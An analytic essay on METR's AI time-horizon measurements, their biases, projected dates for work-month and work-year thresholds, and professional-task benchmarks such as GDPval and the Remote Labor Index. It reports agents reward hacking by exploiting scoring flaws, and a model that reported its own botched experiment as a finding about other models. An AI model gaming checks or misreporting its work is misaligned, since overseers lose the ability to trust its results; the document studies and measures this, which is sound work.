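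Errors in task length bias the result as well as making it less precise. If METR lists a five-hour task as 16 hours and an eight-hour task as two, models will find some tasks easier or harder than their listed lengths suggest. Success will then seem to depend less on length than it really does, so the fitted curve will be too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for this could cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the cut could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Their 80% horizons should perhaps rise by about 20%.

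The choice of tasks also affects the results. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so companies could have trained their models on them, deliberately or not. Leaving these out makes little difference to most models' 50% horizons, but Opus 4.6's falls by 40%, which would take it from 12 hours to about seven. METR traced the drop to high scores on RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine-learning problems, and thinks the model earned them legitimately. *How to game the METR plot* points out that training could distort the results even when the tasks are secret, because their topics are public. In 2025 the leading models had horizons between one and four hours, and only 14 tasks fell in that range. A company that happened to train its model on a few of those topics could have changed the model's measured horizon.

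Agents can also pass a task without doing the work, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. This is called reward hacking. METR flags suspicious runs with automated checks, and several people then review them. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate on tasks longer than eight hours. It also reports that METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered the estimate to 12 after finding a mistake in its curve-fitting.

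The trend is more reliable than any single point on it. If METR happens to choose easy tasks, every model's horizon goes up, but the doubling time stays about the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis with uncertain human times. If all the times were wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from each other, every horizon would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This result covers only errors in timing. New tasks can change the doubling time by more, as they did in the switch to Time Horizon 1.1.

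### Tests of judgement

All the tasks behind the original chart have answers that a program can check. In November METR added tasks that a person has to judge. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI, which is METR's own line of work, and METR researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

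The designs are getting better, though. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can meet the bar without being useful, perhaps because it is competent but not worth the effort of building.

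On coding and optimisation tasks, by contrast, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. This is probably partly because a computer can check the output, as Hassabis said of coding and mathematics. Reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for success, works best on such tasks and is harder to apply to choosing a research direction. METR's original tasks were therefore the kind that training improves most, and the doubling time METR measured on them may be too short for other work.

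This matters most for forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which depend on research taste. Designing a good evaluation takes some of that taste, so METR's small test of evaluation design is arguably better evidence about SAR than a 27-hour time horizon on software tasks. But the test covers only one kind of research, and METR's own staff graded it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, one of the computer scientists who expect AI's economic effects to come slowly, welcomed the tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

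### Unrealistic tasks and unusual people

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. Part of the argument comes from METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. METR's tasks have checkable answers, never require the solver to cooperate or compete with anyone, and seldom involve a limited resource. A single mistake also rarely has serious consequences.

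METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than real work. To find out how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the problem is new or the environment changes while the solver is working. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they were improving about as fast on messy tasks as on clean ones. If that holds more widely, the trend line for messy work would be lower than METR's but about as steep.

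Witkin can fairly reply that a program could score even the messy tasks in this comparison, so the test left out the messiest work. METR's later research gives this reply some support. It found that agents' results drop substantially when the grader considers the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks, since code can pass every test and still be unacceptable to a colleague.

Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, drawn from its peers. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR needed skilled people, since a beginner's time on a programming task would be a poor measure of its length. For a forecast about jobs, the bigger problem is that these people were new to the work and had only the instructions that the AI got.

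Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with the code's maintainers on a few real repairs to METR's own software. The contractors took five to 18 times as long. The AI agents' success rates were in line with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would suggest. METR therefore treats a two-hour task as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. If the same ratio held for longer tasks, a task that took a newcomer 27 hours would take an experienced employee between one and a half and five and a half hours. That range is close to what OpenAI reports from its own research, where agents complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, sees such figures as a sign that METR's chart misleads. The ratio comes from a very small experiment, so it can't settle whether the chart is misleading.

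Other features of the human data make AI look worse than it is. METR averages only the successful attempts, but about half of the attempts at tasks longer than a minute failed (286 of 558 succeeded). Those who failed might have needed much longer, so the listed times are probably too short. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raises AI time horizons by 28–47%. METR may also have given harder tasks to more skilled people. That would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and hide some of the growth in time horizons, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

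*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that if people succeed less often as tasks get longer, it is unfair to expect AI to succeed 50% of the time at every length. Comparing AI with people's success rates suggests that it will match them in roughly 2026–2027, though with a lot of uncertainty. METR puts little weight on these rates because its participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks. Discounting them seems right for most paid work. A contractor who gives up on a test after six hours loses little, while an employee with the same problem would normally come back to it the next morning or ask a colleague.

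### Whether human time measures difficulty

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the "admirable care" with which METR assembled its tasks. One is a payment-processing program that has to match transactions across currencies and time zones, which METR lists at 23 hours 37 minutes. Marcus objects to using this time as a measure of difficulty and considers it a flawed premise for the whole chart.

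Tasks that fit the complaint are easy to find. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), notes that AI can struggle with simple spatial puzzles, yet quickly does some things that would take people an extremely long time. In follow-up work, METR found that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, partly because models see the screen poorly. Even within programming, a task's length can fail to predict whether models succeed. Better-paid jobs presumably take longer, but when OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance jobs with real prices, it found no correlation between a job's price and the models' success rate.

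METR argues that human time is strongly linked to difficulty for models on its own tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' average success rates. But METR also expects horizons in different kinds of economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, which concedes much of Marcus's point. Human time is a usable measure of difficulty within METR's software tasks, but a 27-hour horizon on those tasks doesn't tell us the horizon for accounting or law.

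In October 2026 two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, looked at the link more closely. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced this straight line with a flexible curve and let the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks determine its shape:

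$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

In this formula, $\alpha_j$ is the ability of model *j*, and *f* converts human time into difficulty for AI. All models share the same *f* and slope *β*. If METR's assumption were exactly right, *f* would be a straight line. In a fuller version, Nguyen and Fithian also allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and related tasks to be hard or easy together.

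Nguyen and Fithian found that *f* is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so a 20-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a three-minute one. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new curves also better predicted results on tasks that they had left out of the fitting.

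The straight line holds up reasonably well for longer tasks, but the data are limited. METR had estimated the lengths of most of its tasks above eight hours, and the study doesn't cover the harder tasks of November. Nguyen and Fithian recommend repeating the check whenever a test grows to include longer tasks.

The late-2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of just under four minutes, and by February 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached an hour. Nguyen and Fithian's result suggests that this growth probably overstates how much models improved, because much of it was on the flat stretch. The later increase from one hour to 12 was on the steeper part, so it can't be explained this way. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

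Exponential growth in the horizon is not the same as exponential growth in ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has equal steps, unlike the Celsius scale, where one degree is the same amount of warming at any temperature. Going from one hour to two might be a bigger or smaller improvement than going from 16 to 32. So the chart can't show whether AI's ability is growing faster over time. It can still settle a forecast that a public model will reach a 50% horizon of 40 hours by a given date, provided the forecast names the set of tasks.

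## Projecting a trend to a date

To turn a time horizon into a date, a forecaster needs the current horizon, the horizon that the threshold requires, and the doubling time:

$$\text{months to threshold} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\frac{\text{target horizon}}{\text{current horizon}}$$

The logarithm gives the number of doublings remaining. In November 2026 the best public models had a 50% horizon of 27 hours, and that horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. A month of work, about 167 hours, is 2.6 doublings away. That would take about nine months at the current pace, or 18 at the seven-month doubling time METR first reported in 2025. A year of work, 2,000 hours, is 6.2 doublings away, or about 22 months at the faster pace and 43 at the slower one. Whether AI reaches a work year within two years therefore depends only on the doubling time, which would have to be 3.9 months or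 less. That limit is barely above METR's latest estimate.

For an 80% success rate, the starting point is lower. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of Kwa and colleagues' paper, found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth of 50% horizons. If that ratio still holds, today's 80% horizon is about 5.4 hours, and reaching each threshold takes 2.3 more doublings than at 50%. The two horizons have grown at very similar rates, so the same doubling times can be used for both.

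| Task length and success rate | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling | Longest doubling time that gets there by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work month, 50% | 2.6 | 9 months (September 2027) | 18 months (June 2028) | 9.6 months |
| Work year, 50% | 6.2 | 22 months (October 2028) | 43 months (July 2030) | 4.1 months |
| Work month, 80% | 5.0 | 18 months (May 2028) | 35 months (October 2029) | 5.1 months |
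| Work year, 80% | 8.5 | 31 months (June 2029) | 60 months (November 2031) | 3.0 months |

The last column is probably the most useful, because it turns a question about a distant date into one about a doubling time that METR measures every few months. METR has published doubling times above and below most of these limits. Its January 2026 figure for models since 2019 is 196 days, and at that rate only the work month at 50% arrives by the end of 2028. The figure since 2023 is 131 days, which is fast enough for the work month at 80% to arrive by then as well. The figure since 2024 is 89 days, which is fast enough for all four.

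These dates apply only to tasks like METR's, though readers have often forgotten this. The 2025 paper projected that AI would automate many month-long software tasks within five years, if the results carried over to real software work. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained that people took this as a forecast of AI that could replace most workers. METR's longer tasks averaged only 3.2 out of 16 for messiness and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score at least 9. Second Thoughts also pointed out that AI may improve at a different rate on other kinds of work, just as solar panels and wind turbines fell in price at different rates. If so, a forecaster who knew the current horizon for accounting would still get the wrong date by using the doubling time for software.

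### Putting a range on the date

An error in the current horizon moves every date by the same amount. If the true horizon were 13.5 hours, each threshold would arrive one doubling later. An error in the doubling time moves distant thresholds more. Each extra month per doubling delays the work-month threshold by 2.6 months and the work-year threshold by 6.2 months.

Both errors can be large. The interval Lee reported for Claude Opus 4.6, five to 66 hours, spans 3.7 doublings, or about 13 months at the current pace. Starting from the roughly three-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents complete about half the time would make every date nearly a year later. METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. Starting from 27 hours, AI would reach the work-year threshold in 22 to 33 months across that interval.

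*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, October 2026), a study of whether coding agents will let companies build software instead of buying it, uses a common way of putting a range on such dates. It plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon in METR's January version of the test against the model's release date, and fits a straight line. For models released since 2023, the fitted horizon doubles every 129 days, with a 95% interval of 102 to 154 days.

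To see how much the line depends on which models were in the data, they drew a new list of models at random from the original one, allowing a model to appear more than once or not at all. They refitted the line to the new list and noted when it crossed each threshold. They repeated the process 10,000 times, then dropped the earliest 5% and the latest 5% of dates for each threshold to get a range.

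At 50% success, the line crosses a 40-hour work week around December 2026 and a work month around September 2027, with a range for the work month from April 2027 to February 2028. The work year would follow about 15 months after the work month, at the end of 2028. But when Malo and colleagues fitted the line to all models since 2019, the work month moved to November 2028. Changing the starting year thus shifted the date by 14 months, more than the width of the published range. At 80% success, the first line reaches the work month in September 2028 and the work year in January 2030, while the line fitted to all models since 2019 reaches them in August 2030 and August 2032.

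The study states that its ranges leave out uncertainty about METR's choice of tasks. This omission is serious because, as *How to game the METR plot* notes, so few tasks are near the leading models' limits that one or two extra successes can raise a horizon significantly. Redrawing the list of models can't capture this uncertainty, since every model took the same tasks. METR does redraw the tasks to calculate its own intervals, but they can't account for kinds of task that it never collected.

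Malo and colleagues also followed METR in leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours, where the January test is unreliable. That is reasonable for any one model, but it removes the highest points from the end of the trend line, which probably makes the line too flat and the projected dates too late. Their data stop at April 2026. Extended to late November, their line reaches about 35 hours, somewhat more than the 27 hours METR measured, though METR used different tasks.

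A backtest checks a method by applying it to old data and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. Malo and colleagues fitted a line to frontier models from 2023 and 2024 only, then compared it with the eight frontier models that came later. All eight had longer horizons than the line predicted, and the median was 3.6 times as long. That gap equals about eight months of progress at the recent pace.

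The eight misses in the same direction are not independent, because a single increase in pace around the start of 2025 would make every later model beat the old line. The result suggests that a range based only on the scatter of past models is too narrow, because it assumes that the pace won't change. A forecaster could allow for this by widening the range by about eight months on each side. Widening only the early side would assume that the next change of pace will also be an increase.

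### A straight line or a curve

A straight line on a logarithmic chart means that every doubling takes the same time. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, the line bends upward, and if each takes longer, it flattens. When the first doubling takes *D* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before, *n* doublings take

$$T = D\,\frac{1-r^{\,n}}{1-r}$$

With *D* at 3.6 months, the work month is nine or ten months away whether each doubling is 10% shorter than the last (*r* = 0.9), the same length, or 10% longer (*r* = 1.1). The work year is 17, 22 or 29 months away, respectively. The shape of the curve therefore hardly changes the projected dates for thresholds in 2027, but it greatly changes those for thresholds in late 2028. If every doubling is 10% shorter than the last, infinitely many fit into 36 months, so the formula stops making sense well before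 then.

METR uses a straight line because it fitted the models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It rejects the logistic curve, which rises and then levels off, because it has seen no slowdown. The early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. That is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from the chart, but there may still be one. The comparison also stops at models from March 2025, around when the pace seems to have changed.

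The upward-bending forecast in *AI 2027* also missed, but it was too high. It implied an 80% horizon of about four hours by the end of 2025. In August 2025, tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, that GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes, and another user called this strong evidence against the curve. Claude Opus 4.5 was still at 27 minutes that autumn. But the strongest model in Malo and colleagues' data, released in April 2026, has an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. The curve was badly wrong at the end of 2025 but only a few months early by the following spring, so how accurate it looks depends heavily on when one checks.

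METR's study of Anthropic is the latest evidence that the trend is getting steeper. Since October 2025, the company's own capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributes most of this speedup to AI's help with the research.

Whether the data show a bend depends on which models are on the chart. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that public models alone could be explained by one jump, when Anthropic built Claude Mythos, with the same pace before and after. Once METR added models that Anthropic hadn't released, a single jump no longer fitted. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph several ways and found that a jump followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before also matched the points quite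 well.

A jump brings every later date forward by the same number of months, while a steeper line shortens every later doubling. A line 1.63 times as steep cuts the wait for any threshold by 39%, and one 1.9 times as steep cuts it by 47%. These figures are two readings of the same graph, and if the original wait for the work year was 22 months, the resulting dates differ by about two months. Applying either figure to METR's 3.6-month doubling time would count part of the acceleration twice, because METR estimated that doubling time from recent models, some of which Anthropic built during the speed-up.

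### Converting ECI scores into time horizons

METR can't test every model. In May 2026, for example, it had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Some forecasters fill these gaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks to compare models over time. By October 2026, the index already covered 12 models released in September.

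Naam describes the rule of thumb for the conversion. Among the models METR had tested, about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{old}} \times 2^{(\text{ECI}_{\text{new}}-\text{ECI}_{\text{old}})/5}$$

A model that scores ten points higher should therefore have four times the horizon. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If his estimate is for 50% success, it is fairly close to the 27 hours METR measured. The gap is at most about half a doubling, or two months of progress.

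The rule works less well for rates of progress. dprkay cites a trend of 29 points a year on METR's graph of Anthropic's index. If those points are equivalent to ECI points, time horizons should be doubling about every two months, and the work year would be 13 months away. But METR measured a doubling time of 3.6 months for public models. Perhaps Anthropic's unreleased models are improving much faster than public ones, or a doubling now takes more than five points. The published data aren't enough to tell which, and the two explanations lead to very different dates.

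Converting scores is riskiest for the strongest models, because forecasters derived the rule from models that METR could measure and then apply it to models beyond that range. The two measures have already diverged for Mythos. Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos was close to the existing trend on the ECI, while its time horizon caused widespread alarm. If METR hadn't tested it, the converted score would not have shown the jump. But measurements of horizons that long are very noisy, so the ECI may have been the better guide. Malo and colleagues show ECI scores for recent models but decline to use them to extend METR's line, because the index doesn't measure task length.

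A high ECI score is also weak evidence that a model's work is good enough to use. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models at the top of the index did not meet Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. Naam calculates that converted 80% horizons are 33 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time in the company's own research, and 41 times as long as the equivalent tasks at Google. A factor of 33 is five doublings, so a forecaster who starts from the converted figure for a threshold about everyday research will predict a date 18 months too early, even at the fast pace.

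### Gaps in the record

Fabricio Costa tried to forecast AI milestones from public records and concluded that the records couldn't support the forecast. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) instead audits the evidence up to 12 August 2026. It covers 62 AI systems, which Costa selected partly for their importance and partly because the attempted forecast needed them.

The original plan was to relate time horizons to training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Only seven of the 62 systems have published figures for both. Companies with closed models rarely disclose compute, and Costa found no estimate for any closed model released in 2026. The 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, all have compute estimates, but none has a METR horizon.

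Without those pairs, forecasters have to plot ability against the calendar. To project a date from that plot, they must assume that compute and the other drivers of progress will keep growing as they did during the years on the chart. If spending on compute slows down, the date will be too early, and nothing on the chart will show it. A forecaster who projects compute first and then converts it into ability would at least make the assumption visible, but the conversion would depend on seven models, most of them old.

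Changing the test can also change the measured doubling time. Costa compared the horizons of seven models on METR's original tasks with their horizons on the January 2026 set. Each doubling on the original tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. The ratio would have been 1 if the new tasks had lengthened or shortened every horizon by the same factor. At 1.2, a seven-month doubling time on the original tasks becomes 5.8 months on the new ones, without any change in the models. METR's switch to harder tasks in November could have stretched or compressed the scale again. If it did so by the same factor of 1.2, the work year would be anywhere from 19 to 27 months away at the current apparent doubling time of 3.6 months.

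Seven models are too few to estimate the factor precisely. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 models tested on both versions. For tests scored in percentages, the result also depends on the choice of scale. Costa compared six models' results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with their results on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. When the scale was the logarithm of the odds, which METR uses for its success curves, one step on the old test matched almost exactly one step on the new, but when it was the logarithm of the score itself, one step matched nearly two. Joining two tests into one trend requires choosing a scale, and that choice changes the slope and therefore the projected date.

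The last flaw is dependence on a few sources. METR's January 2026 test supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record, or 73%. Costa calculates that the record is about as diverse as one drawn equally from 1.85 sources. The 73% depends on which systems Costa selected, but most public projections do rely on METR. Its 52 results share tasks, human timings and methods of analysis, so an error in any of these affects all 52. Adding more models makes a projected date look more precise without correcting the error. Malo and colleagues' trend line and the calculation starting from 27 hours both put the work month in September 2027. They used different versions of the test, but METR built and timed both, so their agreement supports that date less than two independent measurements would.

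## Testing AI on professional tasks

METR's trend line covers software tasks. To judge claims about accountants, architects or white-collar work in general, forecasters need tests built from that work. Several now exist, and their results differ widely. In late 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did at least as well as a professional in 71% of comparisons on GDPval. On the Remote Labor Index (RLI), the same model finished 2.5% of projects to a professional standard.

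### Judging one piece of work at a time

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, covers 44 occupations whose workers earn about $3 trillion a year in total. They come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they are the occupations with the largest total pay, excluding those that people mostly do away from a computer.

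People with an average of 14 years' experience in these occupations wrote the tasks. Each task consists of a request like the ones they get at work, any files needed to answer it, and the finished product. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives a legal brief and a nursing care plan as examples of finished products. Other people then reviewed each task at least three times. The average task takes a professional seven hours, and the longest take several weeks. OpenAI has published 220 of the 1,320 tasks.

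To grade an answer, another expert in the same occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled products, which takes over an hour per comparison. The win rate, despite its name, includes ties:

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\text{AI wins} + \text{ties}}{\text{all comparisons}}$$

Because ties count as wins, an AI exactly as good as the professionals would score a little above 50%. If graders called 10% of comparisons a tie and split the rest evenly, its win rate would be 55%. The win rate also doesn't measure how much better or worse the AI's work is. A memo slightly duller than the professional's and a memo full of invented figures each count as one loss.

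Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest of the seven models in the original paper, at 47.6%. By December 2025 the best score was GPT-5.2's 70.9%, which Arora (2025) interprets in *GDPVAL*. OpenAI has since built a second, internal version from longer projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra leads on this version, 6.2 percentage points above GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Those points can't be added to the 70.9% because the tasks are different, and outsiders can't repeat the test.

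The grading was only partly blind. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name, so experts could sometimes guess which work was done by AI. Experts also agreed with each other only 71% of the time. But each model's average score is much steadier than any single verdict because it comes from nine comparisons on each of the 220 tasks.

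Some of the early losses had little to do with professional skill. More than half of the PDFs GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt telling the model to look at its files before submitting them, which removed the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they hadn't followed the instructions.

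*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) estimates that writing GDPval's tasks cost more than $500,000, though they cover fewer than 5% of US occupations. Wan and colleagues built a cheaper alternative, EconEvals, around O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of 1,016 occupations and 18,796 tasks. They searched 4.5 million public chatbot conversations for work questions, but found enough for only 143 of the catalogue's 2,087 work activities. For the others, they had an AI model write requests in the role of a worker. They produced a set of questions comparable to GDPval's for under $1,000.

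An AI judge then decides whether a model's answer is better or worse than that of o3-mini, an older OpenAI model. The resulting scores predict how well models do on GDPval in each occupation better than general benchmarks do. EconEvals could therefore be a quick way to identify the occupations AI is relatively good at. It can't show whether AI has passed a work threshold, because an answer can beat o3-mini's and still not be good enough for an employer to use. Most of the ten models in the study were also cheap or old by late 2026. The best was gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download. The link with GDPval might be weaker among today's leading models.

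### Delivering a whole project

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built the RLI from freelance jobs. Scale AI says they chose freelance projects because each has a clear brief, a price and a finished product. The projects came from 358 verified freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at 240 projects in 23 fields, with more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and cost $200. The average is higher, at about 25 hours and $600, because a few projects are very large.

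Many of the tasks involve pictures, sound or three-dimensional models. In one, the client wants a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone in place of the emerald-cut one, plus realistic images of it in two kinds of gold. In another, the agent gets a recorded voiceover and must produce a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work at least as good, to a standard that a paying client would accept. When the RLI came out in late 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, gives the newest results, from July 2026, which are 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

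The best agent's score rose from six projects out of 240 to 38 in about eight months. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) gave a failure rate above 95% in April, which was accurate because the highest published success rate was then 4.17%. By July the failure rate had fallen to 84%. It is probably lower now, because Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

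Better models account for only part of the increase. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave agents a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two models, because it costs more to run. If every Fable 5 run had used the full $150, each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer's fee. Most runs didn't reach the limit, so the true cost was lower, but a client would also have to pay someone to find the 38 acceptable projects among the 240.

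Two results are not enough to establish a trend, and the date they imply depends on the shape of the curve. If the rate keeps rising by 13 points every eight months, it will reach 50% in spring 2028. The odds of success rose from 1:39 to about 1:5, and if they keep multiplying by the same factor every eight months, the rate will reach 50% around February 2027. Both dates assume that the setup keeps improving along with the models.

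The RLI can also be used to check time horizons, because the freelancers recorded how long each project took. Longer tasks are harder for AI in METR's tests, but success rates on the RLI are flat or rise slightly with project length. Agents fail at some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, and they finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. The Center for AI Safety therefore doesn't publish time horizons for the RLI.

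### Rising tides and crashing waves

MIT FutureTech studied whether AI's progress will take workers by surprise. METR's results suggest that models can go from almost never succeeding at a kind of task to almost always succeeding within a few years. The MIT researchers call this pattern a crashing wave. If it applied across the economy, people in an occupation might see AI fail at nearly all their tasks, then find a few years later that it could do most of them. The alternative is a rising tide, in which AI improves at many tasks at once, without suddenly mastering any single group of them.

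The difference depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An AI with a two-hour time horizon and the slope from the earlier invented example, 0.66 per doubling, succeeds at 88% of 15-minute tasks and 12% of 16-hour tasks. Its horizon must double six times to raise its success on the 16-hour tasks from 12% to 88%, which takes about 22 months at METR's latest pace. With a slope one-third as steep, an AI with the same horizon succeeds at 66% of the short tasks and 34% of the long ones, and going from 12% to 88% on any task takes 18 doublings, or more than five years at the same pace.

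The MIT researchers tested which pattern fits ordinary office work by having workers rate the answers of 41 AI models to thousands of text tasks from a range of jobs. They found gradual improvement across many professions, which fits the rising tide pattern. However, the standard for success was low. Fortune's *MIT finds AI mostly produces minimally sufficient work* (2026) compares the typical result to the work of a "disenchanted intern", which meets the minimum standard but needs a person to improve it.

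The RLI results only partly fit this picture. They also show no steep drop with task length, but the best automation rate grew sixfold in eight months, so a flat curve is not by itself a reason to expect slow progress. The MIT findings were labeled preliminary and came out in April, before Fable 5 and later models changed the RLI results. A study limited to text would also miss progress in operating design or accounting software, where much of the recent improvement may be.

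### Meeting an employer's standard

Epoch AI tests AI on its own staff's work. In a February 2026 trial by researcher Anson Ho, AI failed every task, including moving an article to Substack, and analysing data and writing a publishable article about the results. Claude Opus 4.5's draft of the data article looked fine at first, but it had enough errors of fact and style that Ho would have preferred to start again. Ho gave AI a 5% chance of managing this task by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by about late 2028 or early 2029.

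By October, Epoch AI had turned this into a regular test. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* 11 tasks for six models, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that graders use a list of everything Epoch AI would expect from an employee. The score is the share of that list the model satisfies, and 100% means Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place with 65%.

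Hong repeated the exercise in November with newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt. They also rated their own output above better work by people, so asking them to check their own work would not have helped much.

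The items missing from an average score of 82% may be the hardest, so the score doesn't mean that AI can do 82% of the job. In October, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It gave them so little room to answer that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A model could complete most of a checklist for that experiment and still reach a false conclusion. Epoch AI would have sent back or revised every piece of work in that round if an employee had submitted it.

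The finding that no model passed any task understates what AI can do, because Epoch AI removes tasks from the test when models pass them. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on its first try, so Hong and colleagues dropped that task, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing such tasks, the number of passes will stay near zero while AI takes over more of the work. Anyone forecasting a pass on this test should therefore count the removed tasks.

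### Why the tests disagree

The table sets the five tests side by side.

| Test | Where the tasks come from | Who grades | What counts as success | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals in 44 occupations | Experts in the same occupation | At least as good as a professional's work | 70.9% (December 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | Paid freelance projects | Human evaluators | At least as good as the freelancer's work | 15.8% (July 2026) |
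| MIT FutureTech | Text tasks from many jobs | Workers | Minimally sufficient | Gradual, broad improvement (April 2026) |
| EconEvals | Chatbot users, or an AI playing a worker | An AI judge | Better than o3-mini's answer | Compares models only (2026) |
| Epoch AI's staff tasks | Epoch AI's own work | People at Epoch AI, by hand | Everything expected of an employee | No task passed; best average 82% (November 2026) |

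GDPval and the RLI have almost the same rule for success, yet GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval and 2.5% on the RLI. The greater length of RLI projects does not fully explain the gap. The average RLI project takes 25 hours, about as long as three and a half GDPval tasks. If GPT-5.2 had to do that many GDPval tasks in a row, each with an independent 70.9% chance of success, it would complete all of them about 29% of the time, which is still more than ten times its RLI score. Within the RLI, longer projects are also no harder than shorter ones.

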